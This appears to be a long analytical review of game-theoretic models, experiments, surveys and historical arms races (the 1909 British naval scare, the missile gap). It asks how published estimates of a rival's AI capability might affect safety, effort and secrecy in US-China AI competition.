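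A gap of 1 is the distance a laggard could just make up by dropping every precaution while the leader kept all of its own. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by about 8 months, while the developer's figures imply about 2 months. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory could save 4 months by dropping all its safety work. CAISI's estimate would then be a gap of 2, and the leader would feel no pressure. The developer's figures would give a gap of 0.5, and with enmity at 0.9 the leader would cut its safety to about 0.56. Nobody has a good measurement of how many months safety work takes, so the same published gap could either reassure the leader or alarm it.

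### Adding luck

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues the highest score always wins. Real research is less predictable, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the model to allow for this. Two states race for a powerful military technology. State i has capability xᵢ, chooses safety sᵢ, and has performance kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ. Its expected payoff is

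sᵢ × Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) × sⱼ × Pr(j wins)

and its chance of winning is

Pr(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

The number m, called *decisiveness*, measures how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. When m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning whatever the states do. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% of the time when m is 6, and 99% of the time when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end.

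Luck has its largest effect on close races. If two states are exactly equal and know it, the equations give each a safety level of 2/(ηm), or 1 if that is smaller. With enmity at 0.9, they are perfectly safe when m is 2, choose 0.37 when m is 6, and take almost no precautions when m is 50. Solving the same equations for other gaps gives the following chances of disaster when capabilities are public and enmity is 0.9:

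| Gap in capability | Fully decisive race | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 63% |
| 0.09 | 90% | 62% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 17% |

Close rivals become more careful because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. Distant rivals become slightly more dangerous because the trailing rival now wins about 18% of the time and is much less careful than the leader.

Whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is riskier can depend on how decisive the race is, meaning how little luck affects who wins. When capabilities are public, rivals take fewer risks if they learn they are far apart and more if they learn they are close. The added risk between close rivals is severe in a very decisive race, but they quickly become more careful as luck starts to matter more, so public knowledge loses most of its danger. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak states that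 take risks because they assume they are behind. A little more luck hardly changes their chances, so this danger falls more slowly. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities spread from 0 to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that private knowledge was riskier when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and public knowledge was riskier above that.

The simulation shouldn't carry too much weight. For the same spread of capabilities, the formulas for the fully decisive race give nearly the same risk in both cases, about 49.5%. So in this example, the extra danger from publication arises in races that are quite decisive but still leave something to chance. The article also gives a general condition for when public knowledge is riskier in the fully decisive race, but the printed condition contains (η + 1)³ where the formulas imply (η + 1)². As printed, it wrongly implies that publication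 is safer in the earlier example, where capabilities are spread from 0 to 2.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. This case seems closer to AI, where firms on both sides release their systems. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival. The risk of disaster goes up whether or not the rivals know each other's capabilities.

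An estimate may also change what a state believes about decisiveness. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. US scientists began to conceal their work around 1940, as success looked more likely, and by 1944 spending on the Manhattan Project had reached 0.4% of US GDP. The war is an obvious alternative explanation for both changes. But if the belief that a bomb was achievable contributed to the secrecy, then a report that convinces a government that a technology is within reach could affect secrecy even if it doesn't mention who is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk in this way.

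In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues advise readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including their own.

### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases, sorted by how far behind the laggard was and whether the rivals' capabilities were public. Each entry gives their estimate of how much risk the laggard took.

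| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South African nuclear programme: low | Race for intercontinental missiles: high |
| Public capabilities | Space race: high | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low |

In the missile race, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States was ahead but acted as if it were far behind, so this case is evidence about how a state responds to a gap it believes exists. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have avoided the American build-up if it had proved its boasts, because the United States would have competed less if it had known it was far behind. That is hard to believe, because the United States was a superpower with the money to catch up.

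Emery-Xu and colleagues' evidence that a known, large gap has a calming effect comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries such as Argentina and Brazil stayed out of a nuclear race. But the treaty offered these countries peaceful nuclear technology, and they risked strong international retaliation if they built weapons. Either could explain their restraint, even if the size of the gap had no effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves mention that North Korea, a weak state, built nuclear weapons anyway, which they attribute to high enmity.

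The space race fits better, at least in its timing. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority but raised it after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The first American satellite followed in January 1958. But the United States was reacting to a satellite in orbit, which is much harder to doubt than an estimate. The case is also better evidence of a faster pace than of reduced safety, and Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the overall risk was probably lower than in other races.

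South Africa kept its bomb programme hidden and no race followed, but the superpowers that might have reacted had already had nuclear weapons for decades. This was probably not a close race that secrecy kept from intensifying.

In all four cases, the model describes how a state behaves when it learns, or fails to learn, how strong its rival is. It therefore applies to the estimator's side but is much less useful for explaining the target. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles and South Africa's concealment were both choices about what a rival should know, and the model takes what the rivals know as given. Emery-Xu and colleagues list voluntary disclosure and espionage as subjects for later work.

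The target of an estimate already knows its own capability, but it can still learn about its rival's if the estimate compares the two sides, as most estimates of Chinese AI do. A Chinese laboratory can itself test the American models on sale, so it would learn mainly about unreleased models from such an estimate.

### Laggards who give up and laggards who gamble

A competitor who hears of a rival's progress learns that the project may be feasible, but also that the rival may finish first. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) study a contest whose participants learn about feasibility from their own efforts and their competitors' gradual progress. They find that information about the state of the contest can reduce uncertainty about feasibility but can also make laggards put in less effort.

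The two kinds of news can have opposite effects on a firm's decision to stay in a race. Suppose staying in costs 15 and the prize is worth 100. The firm thinks there is a 40% chance that the project is feasible and, if so, a 50% chance of winning. Its expected prize is 20, so it continues. Then it hears that a rival has completed the first half of the project. It now thinks the project is 80% likely to be feasible, but its chance of winning has fallen. If that chance is now 30%, the expected prize rises to 24 and the firm has more reason to continue. If it is 15%, the expected prize falls to 12 and the firm gives up.

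When an American model does something new, Chinese laboratories learn that it can be done, whereas they learn mostly their position in the race from an estimate that Chinese models are 8 months behind. If this is right, estimates of a large gap should discourage laggards more than the rival's releases do. This probably applies better to firms, which can put their money into another product, than to governments that regard AI as a matter of national security.

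Bimpikis and colleagues write for a contest designer who controls the awards and the release of information. An estimator who wants its rival to quit has some of the designer's control over when information is released, but can't control what the rival learns elsewhere.

A laggard that doesn't give up may take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is only a little less capable than the leader, it cuts corners on safety to have a chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

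*Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches nearly the opposite result from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which equal rivals are the most dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, and caution can only reduce their chance of winning, whereas in *Safety Not Guaranteed* states also learn by waiting. A state that has caught up may therefore do better by waiting, while a frustrated laggard may not expect another chance. So an estimate showing a narrower gap could calm a bitter rivalry or make it worse, depending on whether the competitors think they have time to wait.

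Emery-Xu and colleagues credit an earlier version of the Stafford work with the further finding that a state which overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk. But they also say that in this model both sides know each other's capability, so neither could overestimate the other. The claim is plausible, and it agrees with the Richardson example in the previous section in which both sides treat arms as complements, but it needs to be tested in a model where a state can misjudge its rival's capability.

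*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between them is in a middle range. A government that relied on a wrong estimate of the gap might refuse a workable deal or offer one that its rival has no reason to keep.

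### Progress that stays hidden for a while

Outsiders usually see an AI system only when its developer releases it, by which time the developer may have something better. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study how this delay affects restraint. Two firms each choose a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, in which case a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

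Without any delay, the outcome depends on the risk that racing creates. If that risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety research. If it is above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, both racing and restraint can last, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader facing a rival determined to race would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing, so it won't slow down alone.

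If a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a delay, a firm that secretly starts racing while its rival holds back can build a lead before anyone notices. If safety research advances at half the maximum speed, a six-month delay gives that firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle range of risk, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough, provided the danger stays below the upper limit however far the firms advance. At very high risk, they can sustain it whatever the delay, because even a firm that cheated successfully would be too likely to destroy its own profits.

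This is a good argument for public estimates. An outside body that could accurately judge what a laboratory has built but not released would shorten the delay and make restraint easier to maintain. A leaderboard of released models wouldn't help, since it measures what rivals can already see.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time, and both may race until there is a disaster. With faster detection both eventually stop, but the drawback is that each would prefer to stop second.

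Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that the rival never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust, better detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because a firm that would have stopped unconditionally now loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. The early stop becomes possible again only when detection is even faster. A modest improvement in what rivals know about each other may therefore be worse than no improvement.

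Both papers are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. In both, the delay is fixed by assumption, and no firm decides to hide.

### When hiding is a choice

Some older work outside the AI literature treats concealment as a decision. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage research race in which a competitor that has an intermediate result can delay announcing it or conceal it. The Republic of Agora (2024) describes a model of crisis bargaining by the CSIS Futures Lab, part of a Washington think tank, in which a state decides whether to reveal a new military capability. One reason to reveal it is to signal instead of taking more direct action. Neither model includes an outside body that publishes its own estimate of a competitor's capabilities, so a secret lasts until the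 competitor reveals it.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, both sides in a fully decisive race want whichever arrangement, secrecy or openness, makes the leader more careful. The leader always wins such a race, and the laggard's payoff is always (1 − η) times the leader's safety, where η is enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the two capabilities are 1.5 and 1.05. The leader's safety is then 0.5 if both capabilities are public and 0.79 if both are private, so both sides gain from secrecy. If the laggard's capability were only 0.3, the leader would choose complete safety when capabilities were public, and both sides would gain from openness.

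So a target that is close behind has a reason to hide how close it is, and the estimator's side would be better off not knowing. But neither side can tell that the race is close without the information that does the harm. A state that announced it was hiding because the race was close would reveal the secret.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter each other from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Fudenberg and Koh write that this proposal and a 2026 one by the AI Futures Project describe how threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. A state that expects to lose its project before benefiting from it has less reason to start, and its rival then has less reason to race.

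The threat depends on each side being able to tell how far the other has got. One objection is that it rewards hiding. Suppose that finishing a project is worth 100 to a state, and that secrecy reduces this by 30 because the work has to go on at scattered sites with fewer people and no customers. Without a threat, the state works openly and gets 100 instead of 70. Now suppose its rival will destroy any project it detects. An open project is then worth nothing, while a hidden one with a 40% chance of detection is worth 30 on average (60% of 100, minus 30), so the state hides. The threat deters the project only if the chance of detecting a hidden one is above 70%. Otherwise it leads the state to hide work it would have done openly.

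Defenders of the proposal could reply that the threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to be open, for the same reason that a state with a primitive weapons programme gains from inspection in Bas and Coe's model. This reply assumes that both sides agree on how much progress would provoke sabotage, and that inspectors can measure how close a programme is to that point. A large data centre is hard to hide, but its size doesn't show what the developers have trained inside it or how efficient their methods are.

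Public estimates would matter more under this arrangement than in any of the races above. An accurate estimate makes detection more likely and so supports the threat, unless the target also learns from it which sources to close. An estimate that is too high could lead to an attack on a project that posed no such danger, like the mistaken wars in Bas and Coe's model.

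## Experiments on competitors who can see a rival's progress

The models in the last two sections include assumptions about how competitors respond to news of a rival's progress. Experimenters can test some of them by showing a rival's progress to some participants and hiding it from others.

### Contests with a leaderboard

Seeing a rival's progress can encourage or discourage a competitor, depending on how close the contest is. Suppose another week of work costs 5 and the prize is worth 100. If two competitors are level, the week might raise one's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, an expected gain of 20. If that competitor is far behind, the week might raise the chance only from 1% to 3%, an expected gain of 2, so it makes sense to stop. A competitor who is far ahead also has little to gain from the extra week.

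Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, tested the net effect on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. They randomly assigned 220 University of Illinois students to 44 contests of five people. The students had ten days to work out the missing values of a mathematical function, and the most accurate student in each contest won a $50 gift card. A randomly chosen half of the contests had a leaderboard showing everyone's scores in real time. These contests received about 39 submissions on average, versus about 8 in the others. Their winning scores were also better, by about 30% of the average winning score.

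This probably overstates the effect of seeing a rival's score, because students without a leaderboard didn't see their own scores either. Even without rivals, a student who gets a score back might submit again to find out whether a change helped. An AI company can already score its own models, so it learns much less from a foreign leaderboard.

A simulation in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of news about rivals. Lemus and Marshall fitted a model to 57 large Kaggle contests and used it to calculate what would have happened if competitors had seen only their own scores. They estimated that the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so these figures depend on how accurately the model predicts behavior without one.

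In those contests, a team's latest submission was also about 2.8 percentage points more likely to be its last when the team was one standard deviation further behind the best score. This relationship was almost absent among the strongest quarter of teams. After somebody raised the best score substantially, teams that would finish in the top ten submitted about 5% more, while the rest submitted about 4% less. Some of this difference may arise because teams that keep working are more likely to finish in the top ten.

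*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) found a similar split among 2,775 contestants whom organisers randomly assigned to 755 software contests. Most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. The study varied the number of rivals, not what contestants knew about them, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't test disclosure.

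If AI developers behave like these contestants, a published ranking would lead the strongest Chinese laboratories to work harder and weaker ones to switch to other work. The leading programmes could then speed up even as the number of programmes fell.

Leaderboards don't always increase effort. *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) studies contests in which players pay for each random draw and the best draw wins. It shows mathematically that a public leaderboard can lead to fewer draws and a worse winning result when the contest has a fixed end date. The paper's laboratory results were largely consistent with this. The Kaggle contests also had fixed end dates, so a deadline alone can't explain the different results.

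Lemus and Marshall found that a leaderboard increased effort more when each attempt was expensive relative to the prize, and when strong competitors' scores varied a lot. When scores vary, the lead changes often, so a competitor who is behind has more reason to continue. Training a frontier AI model is expensive and the best model changes every few months, which suggests that AI rankings encourage competitors more than they discourage them. But a laboratory that expects export controls to keep it behind permanently has less reason to expect that it will ever take the lead.

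### A simulated AI race

Competitors can also go faster by taking more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies whether people do this more when they are behind. It analyses the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the company that got furthest won a prize. But the more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely it was to suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned.

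Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often people chose Unsafe, and people's general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

The other findings come from unplanned analyses. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high for a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival. When both had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26% lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead.

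The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. The evidence better supports the finding that people copy a rival's recklessness. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that even this is a correlation, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

Every participant could see the rival's progress and past choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have acted more safely without this information. It does suggest that the effect of an estimate depends on what it covers. A report that a rival is skipping safety tests might lower safety more than a report that the rival is ahead.

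### Arms races in the laboratory

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, varied what players could see. They paired 228 undergraduates at Monash University for a 13-round game. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all earlier lottery earnings and 90% of later ones, and could never strike back. If the two had equal numbers, a strike disabled both. An attacker with fewer rockets disabled only itself. The instructions avoided military language and called the rockets "tokens".

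Many players armed and attacked. Striking cost money and earned nothing, so players who cared only about money, and believed their rivals did too, would have done neither.

| What players faced | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's rockets visible | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Rival's rockets hidden | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| Visible, and one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
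| The same head start, plus a chance to trade | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

Hiding the rockets made almost no difference to average spending but cut strikes by more than three quarters. When rockets were visible, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike. In nine of those 13, the leader struck as soon as it was one rocket ahead. When rockets were hidden, one player was ahead at some point in 16 pairs, but neither player knew it and nobody in those pairs attacked.

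The evidence on whether visibility made players arm more is less clear. A strike ends the arms race, and almost half of the strikes with visible rockets came in the second round, which cut spending short. Among pairs that avoided a strike, average spending was AU$10.38 with visible rockets and AU$7.96 with hidden ones. Abbink and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that visibility encourages arming. But in 12 of the 16 peaceful pairs with visible rockets, both players had bought a rocket in every round, so neither ever had a lead to exploit. Those pairs may have stayed peaceful because they armed heavily, which would raise the group's average spending even if visibility did not encourage arming.

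Small gaps were the most dangerous. When one player started half a rocket ahead, 15 of the 21 strikes happened while the two were still half a rocket apart. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A player with a small lead is able to strike and has reason to fear losing that lead. In this position, an accurate estimate could be worse for the weaker side than no estimate, so the weaker side would want to hide its progress.

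Trade reduced strikes from 70% to 27% of pairs in the last version of the game, although spending on rockets didn't change significantly. Players who agreed on how to divide AU$7 received their shares instead of that round's lottery earnings. The AU$7 was always more than their two lottery payments combined, and a strike ended the trade for both. The drop in strikes suggests that a rival's reaction to an estimate depends partly on what it would lose from a confrontation.

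The strike in this game cost less than the lowest lottery payment in a single round. A government that attacked another country's AI programme would lose far more. An export control would bring losses closer to those in the game, but it can't destroy what the target has already built. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the temptation to act on a small lead than about how often a government would do so.

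Abbink and colleagues decided who could see the rockets, so their players had no choice about concealing them. Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, let players refuse when a rival asked to inspect their arms before making a move. He studied how players used these inspections to communicate their intentions. But no outsider published an estimate that a player might want to confirm or discredit.

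A player who shows restraint may not reassure its rival much. In Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test of the security dilemma, attempts at reassurance succeeded less often than theory predicted, and their success depended on how much the players already trusted each other. An estimate showing that a target is weaker than people feared might also reassure them less than expected.

### Surveys about threatening rivals

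Survey experiments can test how ordinary people in rival countries interpret each other's behaviour. For *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran parallel experiments in China and the United States and found signs of security dilemma reasoning in both publics. Considering the situation from the other country's point of view did not reliably help, though it would be the obvious remedy if spirals come from the failure of empathy that Jervis described. Its effect depended on what people already believed about the rival, and it could make them more hostile.

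Abbe (2026), reviewing research on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that using perspective taking to correct misperceptions carries risks. Explaining to American officials how an American estimate looks to Chinese officials might therefore not reassure them. An American who already thinks China wants to dominate may conclude that Chinese officials will use the estimate to plan their next move.

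Experts speaking in public can change how people treat a rival. *War or Peace?* (2017) describes two studies of a game in which participants could attack a partner first for fear that the partner would attack them. In one study, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews in which experts described the economic ties between the United States and China either more positively or more negatively. It reports that the positive interviews reduced attacks on Chinese partners, while the negative ones made participants angrier about China's rise and increased attacks. The attacks were mostly defensive. The interviews covered trade, not military or technical strength, but as with a published estimate, people heard an expert's judgement and then acted towards someone from the rival country.

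An estimator's boasting may also make it harder for the target to hold back. In an experiment during the US-China trade war, Quek and his co-authors found some effective ways for the Chinese government to present a compromise at home as a victory. But the United States could undermine this effort by describing the outcome as its own victory in the same terms, even if the United States had backed down. If the same is true of AI, an American announcement that China has lost the race could make a Chinese slowdown look like surrender.

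### Surveys about a rival's AI

An early survey experiment on AI suggests that warnings about falling behind may add little to what people already believe. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that researchers first told all their American respondents that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article urging the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead, which hardly changed their views. An article warning that the race could cause a catastrophic war lowered agreement with more military investment by 27%. Because even the comparison group had just read about an arms race, the experiment may understate how much an alarming message would affect someone who hasn't heard one.

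No large randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether telling people that a rival is ahead or behind in AI changes their support for speed, spending or safety rules. The closest evidence comes mostly from ordinary polls. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in which 39% supported developing AI weapons, rising to 53% if another country was believed to be building them. If the same people answered both questions, some may have changed their second answer because the contrast made the point of the questions obvious.

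Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that a majority of American voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Americans also care about the lead. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. An alarming estimate may therefore win more public support for military spending than for removing safety rules.

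There is less evidence about China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries, including China and the United States, in which respondents compared policies whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international regulation to national regulation. The experiment didn't vary which country was ahead, so it shows only that people preferred safety before hearing an estimate of a rival's capabilities.

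A small informal experiment, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, did include concealment by a rival. One group imagined being a US president whose advisers reported that China had made an AI breakthrough and was hiding it, and 38% of them authorised a military strike. This group also thought future cooperation more likely than a comparison group did. For example, they put the chance that the two countries would ever allow mutual inspections of their AI laboratories at 28%, compared with 23% in the other group. These estimates were forecasts of cooperation, not statements of support for it. The scenario also combined a breakthrough, concealment and a recommendation to attack, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

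### From participants to states and AI firms

The contest findings, like the theory that laggards give up, probably apply better to companies than to governments, which are less free to quit. Governments also make decisions in groups. In a large experiment by Kertzer and his co-authors, groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, and changed their minds less in response to new information. If officials behave similarly, an alarming first estimate could have an effect that later corrections don't undo.

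Most of the contests and laboratory games also supplied true information from a neutral source. Kaggle teams have no reason to suspect that a rival is using the leaderboard against them, but a Chinese AI lab may well suspect this of an American government evaluation. It may then discount a low score or look for the motive behind a high one, so the effect of the evaluation could be quite different in size from that of a leaderboard.

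The evidence is weakest on secrecy. Lemus and Marshall looked for signs that Kaggle teams held back their best work until late in a contest, when rivals would have less time to respond. They found none, since entries that substantially raised the top score arrived evenly over time. But a team had to submit its work to learn how well it performed on the hidden test data. An AI company can get most of that feedback from private tests, so it has less to lose by holding back its work.

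No experiment appears to measure whether people conceal more after a public accusation. The rocket game could be adapted to do this by letting players pay to hide their rockets and having a third party publish an estimate in some pairs but not others. The difference in how often players paid to hide would measure the estimate's effect on secrecy. Including some wrong estimates would also show whether players hide because they have been found out or because they resent a false accusation.

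## Arms races in which estimates of the rival were published

Experimenters can control what competitors know about each other, but their participants play for small sums. The governments in this section spent fortunes, partly because of published claims about a rival. Everyone agreed that the rival was arming, but people disagreed about how fast it was building and how good its weapons were. Historians have since found the true figures for most of these disputes and can check what the rival did after the claims appeared.

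### The British naval scare of 1909

Based on the shipbuilding timetable set by German law, the British expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts, the newest type of large warship, by the spring of 1912. In early 1909 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, warned that Germany might have 17 by then and possibly 21, while Britain would have 18. The warning soon became public. After months of argument, Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts, up from two the year before. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, Germany had only ten in the spring of 1912.

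The Admiralty had evidence of both Germany's capacity to build battleships and its actual construction. In 1906 Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, toured the shipyards and reported that six of them could each finish a battleship within two years. By 1908 the director of naval intelligence thought Germany could start eight or nine battleships a year, against a British maximum of six. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that shipyards had already received orders for two battleships that weren't due to be ordered until the following April. Dumas's successor, Herbert Heath, confirmed the story. In February 1909 Trevor Dawson, an executive of the arms firm Vickers who gathered intelligence for the Admiralty, walked across the ice outside a shipyard in Danzig and saw that workers had begun the keel of a large battleship.

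The Admiralty was right about the early orders. At the end of March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's building programme, admitted to the German parliament that he had promised contracts for two ships months ahead of schedule. But the Admiralty wrongly inferred that Germany would finish the ships early. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large warship. The German navy made hasty design changes and inspected parts late, and the firms that made nearly all its armour plate rarely met their deadlines. British visitors had seen the excellent yards and gun factories but knew little about these delays.

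David Lloyd George, who opposed the extra ships as chancellor, dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip". Some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exaggerating to get more money, but Seligmann thinks its leaders believed their own figures. Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, had strictly opposed higher defence spending, yet he risked his career to ask for more. One admiral repeated the figures 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague he had no reason to mislead. The Admiralty also distrusted an arms manufacturer who sent it alarming news about German gun factories, because he stood to profit from a British build-up.

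The Admiralty may have had the correct explanation for the early orders. Dumas later claimed that in August 1908 he told Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, that German yards were starting ships early to keep their men in work during a slump. Ten days after they met, Fisher wrote to McKenna about a report with almost the same explanation. In March 1909, Tirpitz gave this explanation for one of the two ships and added that he had wanted a better price.

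Germany's clearest reaction to the scare was to disclose more. Under pressure from the British claims, Tirpitz admitted ordering ships early, and in November 1910 the German chancellor gave the British government official completion dates for German ships. Neither step did much to restore trust. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships early, so after his admission British naval leaders saw little reason to believe he would not also receive them early. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". When the completion dates arrived, the prime minister insisted that the German programme had run ahead of schedule, as ministers had claimed in 1909.

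There is little evidence that the scare made Germany more secretive. The Danzig yard refused Heath's request for a visit in August 1908, months before the scare became public. Heath took a later refusal as a sign that the yard was hiding its progress on a battleship, so German secrecy probably made the British estimate more alarming.

The effect on Germany's pace is harder to judge. The ten ships of 1912 don't show whether Germany sped up in response, because yards needed at least three years per ship and must have started them by about the time of the scare. A reaction would show up in later orders and laws. Tirpitz had already sped up dreadnought construction through an amendment to the naval law, which German parties were calling for in the summer of 1907. The next amendment came in March 1912 and added three dreadnoughts over five years, according to the popular history site Mental Floss.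 That was three years after the scare but less than a year after the Moroccan crisis of 1911, when Britain and Germany seemed close to war. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, called 1911 the only real crisis in Anglo-German relations between 1904 and 1914. The dates support his account, although he had an obvious interest in playing down a scare that his own contracts had set off.

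1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, describes German fear of an imminent British attack in this period. Britain's eight new ships could explain that fear at least as well as the published figures. Seligmann relied mostly on British archives, so he could have missed a private German reaction to the estimate.

### The missile gap

Soviet leaders encouraged some of the American overestimates of the 1950s. According to Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020), the Soviet air force flew its small fleet of M-4 bombers at a 1955 air show in a way that made the fleet look much larger. Two years later the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, began to boast that his factories were mass-producing missiles. In late 1957, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs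 by the early 1960s. Their estimates were secret, but similar figures soon appeared in newspapers and in speeches by politicians, who accused President Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap". Emery-Xu and colleagues count only 4 Soviet ICBMs in 1961, a tenth of the American number.

Fear of a gap sped up American missile building at first, but it is a weaker explanation for the eventual size of the force. The United States put 1,000 ICBMs in silos, most of them after its intelligence agencies concluded in 1961 that the Soviet Union was behind. The air force, its contractors and their supporters in Congress wanted the missiles whether or not there was a gap.

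The overestimate may have slowed the Soviet buildup. Khrushchev knew how few ICBMs he had, but as long as foreigners believed he had many, he got some of the benefits of a large force without paying for one. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, ambiguity protects an unarmed state in much the same way. But Khrushchev also had a technical reason to wait for a better missile, since his first ICBM was expensive and took many hours to prepare for launch.

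In 1961 new satellite photographs convinced American officials that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. Mahnken cites President Kennedy calling Khrushchev's bluff as an example of a government revealing what it knows about a rival's weakness. Khrushchev learned from the speech that Washington knew how few ICBMs he had and was willing to say so.

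Some historians think the speech helped bring Soviet missiles to Cuba the following year. In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to send medium- and intermediate-range missiles there. He had plenty of these, and from Cuba they could reach the United States. Sending them was a quick way to make up for a shortage of ICBMs that he could no longer hide.

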